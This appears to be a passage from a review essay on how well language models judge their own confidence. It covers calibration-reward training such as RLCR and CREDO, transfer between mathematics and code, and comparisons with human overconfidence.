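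In a rare comparison between kinds of task, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that failure was easier to predict on recall than on multi-step reasoning, and easier on tasks with an objective answer than on subjective ones, even with the best rating for each kind. The first result agrees with the Atlas, where formal questions came last. The second is the nearest thing to support for the idea that models judge themselves better in fields where answers can be checked, but less reliable marking of the subjective tasks could produce the same difference.

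### Paying for accurate confidence

The most direct intervention is to reward a model for stating the right probability. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single forecast. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

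*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when *q* = *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving its real chance of being right. The first term grows with *p*, so finding a better answer also raises the reward. If the chance of being right is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.20 for a stated confidence of 100%. Under the ordinary reward, both would average 0.60.

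The choice of penalty matters because some scoring rules punish confident errors without limit. Under one of these, the common logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model stated that chance honestly. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

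| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy. On the other sets, most of the calibration gain over ordinary training remained, though an error of 21 points is still large. Discrimination carried over almost completely. So this training did more than lower confidence ratings, whereas Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that most training for people does only that.

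A similar model trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 10 points on mathematical problems, compared with 26 after ordinary training. Fan and colleagues tested how well such training transfers between mathematics and programming. In the table, "other field" means code for the mathematics tests and mathematics for the code tests.

| Test and training method | ECE, trained in same field | ECE, trained in other field | AUROC, same field | AUROC, other field |
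|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers only | 20 points | 34 points | 0.775 | 0.734 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 16 | 17 | 0.831 | 0.815 |
| Code, correct answers only | 18 | 32 | 0.753 | 0.721 |
| Code, RLCR | 8 | 23 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

After RLCR, the ability to rank answers again carried over to other fields with little loss. The overall level of confidence carried over less reliably. On code, a model trained on mathematics had three times the calibration error of one trained on code. Although the level is easier to correct than the ranking, here it seems to need new feedback in each field.

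In CREDO, Fan and colleagues' method, the model expresses confidence through two reserved words, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of writing a number. Its confidence is the probability it gives the high-confidence word divided by the total probability it gives both. If the probabilities are 30% for high and 10% for low, confidence is 75%. This value can vary smoothly, so training can adjust it directly, whereas RLCR relies on the model trying different written numbers and reinforces those that receive higher rewards.

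In one training run, CREDO reached a calibration error of 9 points and an AUROC of 0.93 in mathematics, and 5 points and 0.87 in code. When trained on code alone, it had an average error of 12 points in mathematics. When the researchers kept the two words but trained them only through rewards, the error in mathematics was 26 points, so the smooth scale was not enough by itself.

These results are strong evidence against the view that overconfidence is built into language models. The training reward depends on an answer key, and every set of questions in both studies has one. If developers train confidence where answers are easy to mark, models may well come to judge themselves better in mathematics and code than in essays, because they will have had feedback there. Neither study tested whether the benefit extends to work that a judge has to grade. Fan and colleagues suggest training on graded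 open-ended tasks next, but a model rewarded for predicting a grader's marks would also learn the grader's mistakes.

### A shared problem, or a resemblance

Researchers who compare models with people disagree more about what to call these results than about the results themselves. Michael and colleagues, among them the psychologist Don Moore, treat overconfidence as a problem for any judge with imperfect information. They attribute it to a noisy signal of accuracy, and contrast this with explanations of human overconfidence that rely on motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. A machine without such motives might be better calibrated if motives were the main cause, but it should show the same hard-easy effect as people if noise is the cause. Models did show that effect in LifeEval.

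That inference has a gap, because a model could pick up overconfidence from human text shaped by vanity without being vain itself. The LifeEval results show that a hard-easy effect doesn't require a motive in whoever states the number, but they can't rule out that motives play a part in people.

Steyvers and Peters see both parallels and differences between people and models. In one theory, people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in much the same way, by asking it a question many times and counting how often the answers match. This parallel is between a theory of people and a measuring technique, because a model that writes "90%" after a single answer has not compared many answers. The other parallels they draw are closer. People and models both tend to be overconfident, and both improve with training.

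A person's confidence is thought to rest on a second look at the judgement they have just made, whereas a model may not make a second assessment unless someone asks for it. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence predicts its behaviour separately from its answer probabilities. This is some evidence that models do make a second assessment when asked, though the researchers say the finding is consistent with that interpretation but does not establish it.

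A sceptic can argue that the human causes have no counterpart in a model at all. A student who overrates her essay has a reputation to protect, a self-image as a good writer, and years of marks that she remembers selectively. A chatbot has none of these, and it starts most conversations with no record of how its earlier answers turned out. Several results fit this view. Models change their estimates when told to play a different person, though their accuracy stays about the same, and most of the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested raised their estimates after a task where people lowered theirs. A single round of training raised one model's stated confidence from about 93% to about 100%, and training with another reward cut the same model's calibration error to 3 points, whereas no one has changed a person's self-image in a comparable way.

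Whether a model has a motive may matter less than it seems, though. Steyvers and Peters note that apparent overconfidence can be the best policy for someone whose rewards favour it. Preference training can reward a model in this way, so it can have the same effect as a wish to impress, even if the model has no such wish. Training also gives a model far more feedback than anyone receives in a career, even if the model doesn't remember it.

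Each view leaves something unexplained. Noise can explain a slope that is too shallow, but not why a base model should settle on 93% or why an answer should seem more likely to be right when it appears in the model's own turn. Those who think the resemblance is superficial have to explain why GPT-4o's responsiveness on science quizzes, or the average model's in LifeEval, falls within the range that experiments find in people. They also have to explain why effort, a cue that people use, predicts a model's failures. Imitation of human text could explain the numbers. To test this, one could train two small models on text that differs only in how sure the writers say they are, give both the same rewards afterwards, and see how much of the difference between them remains.
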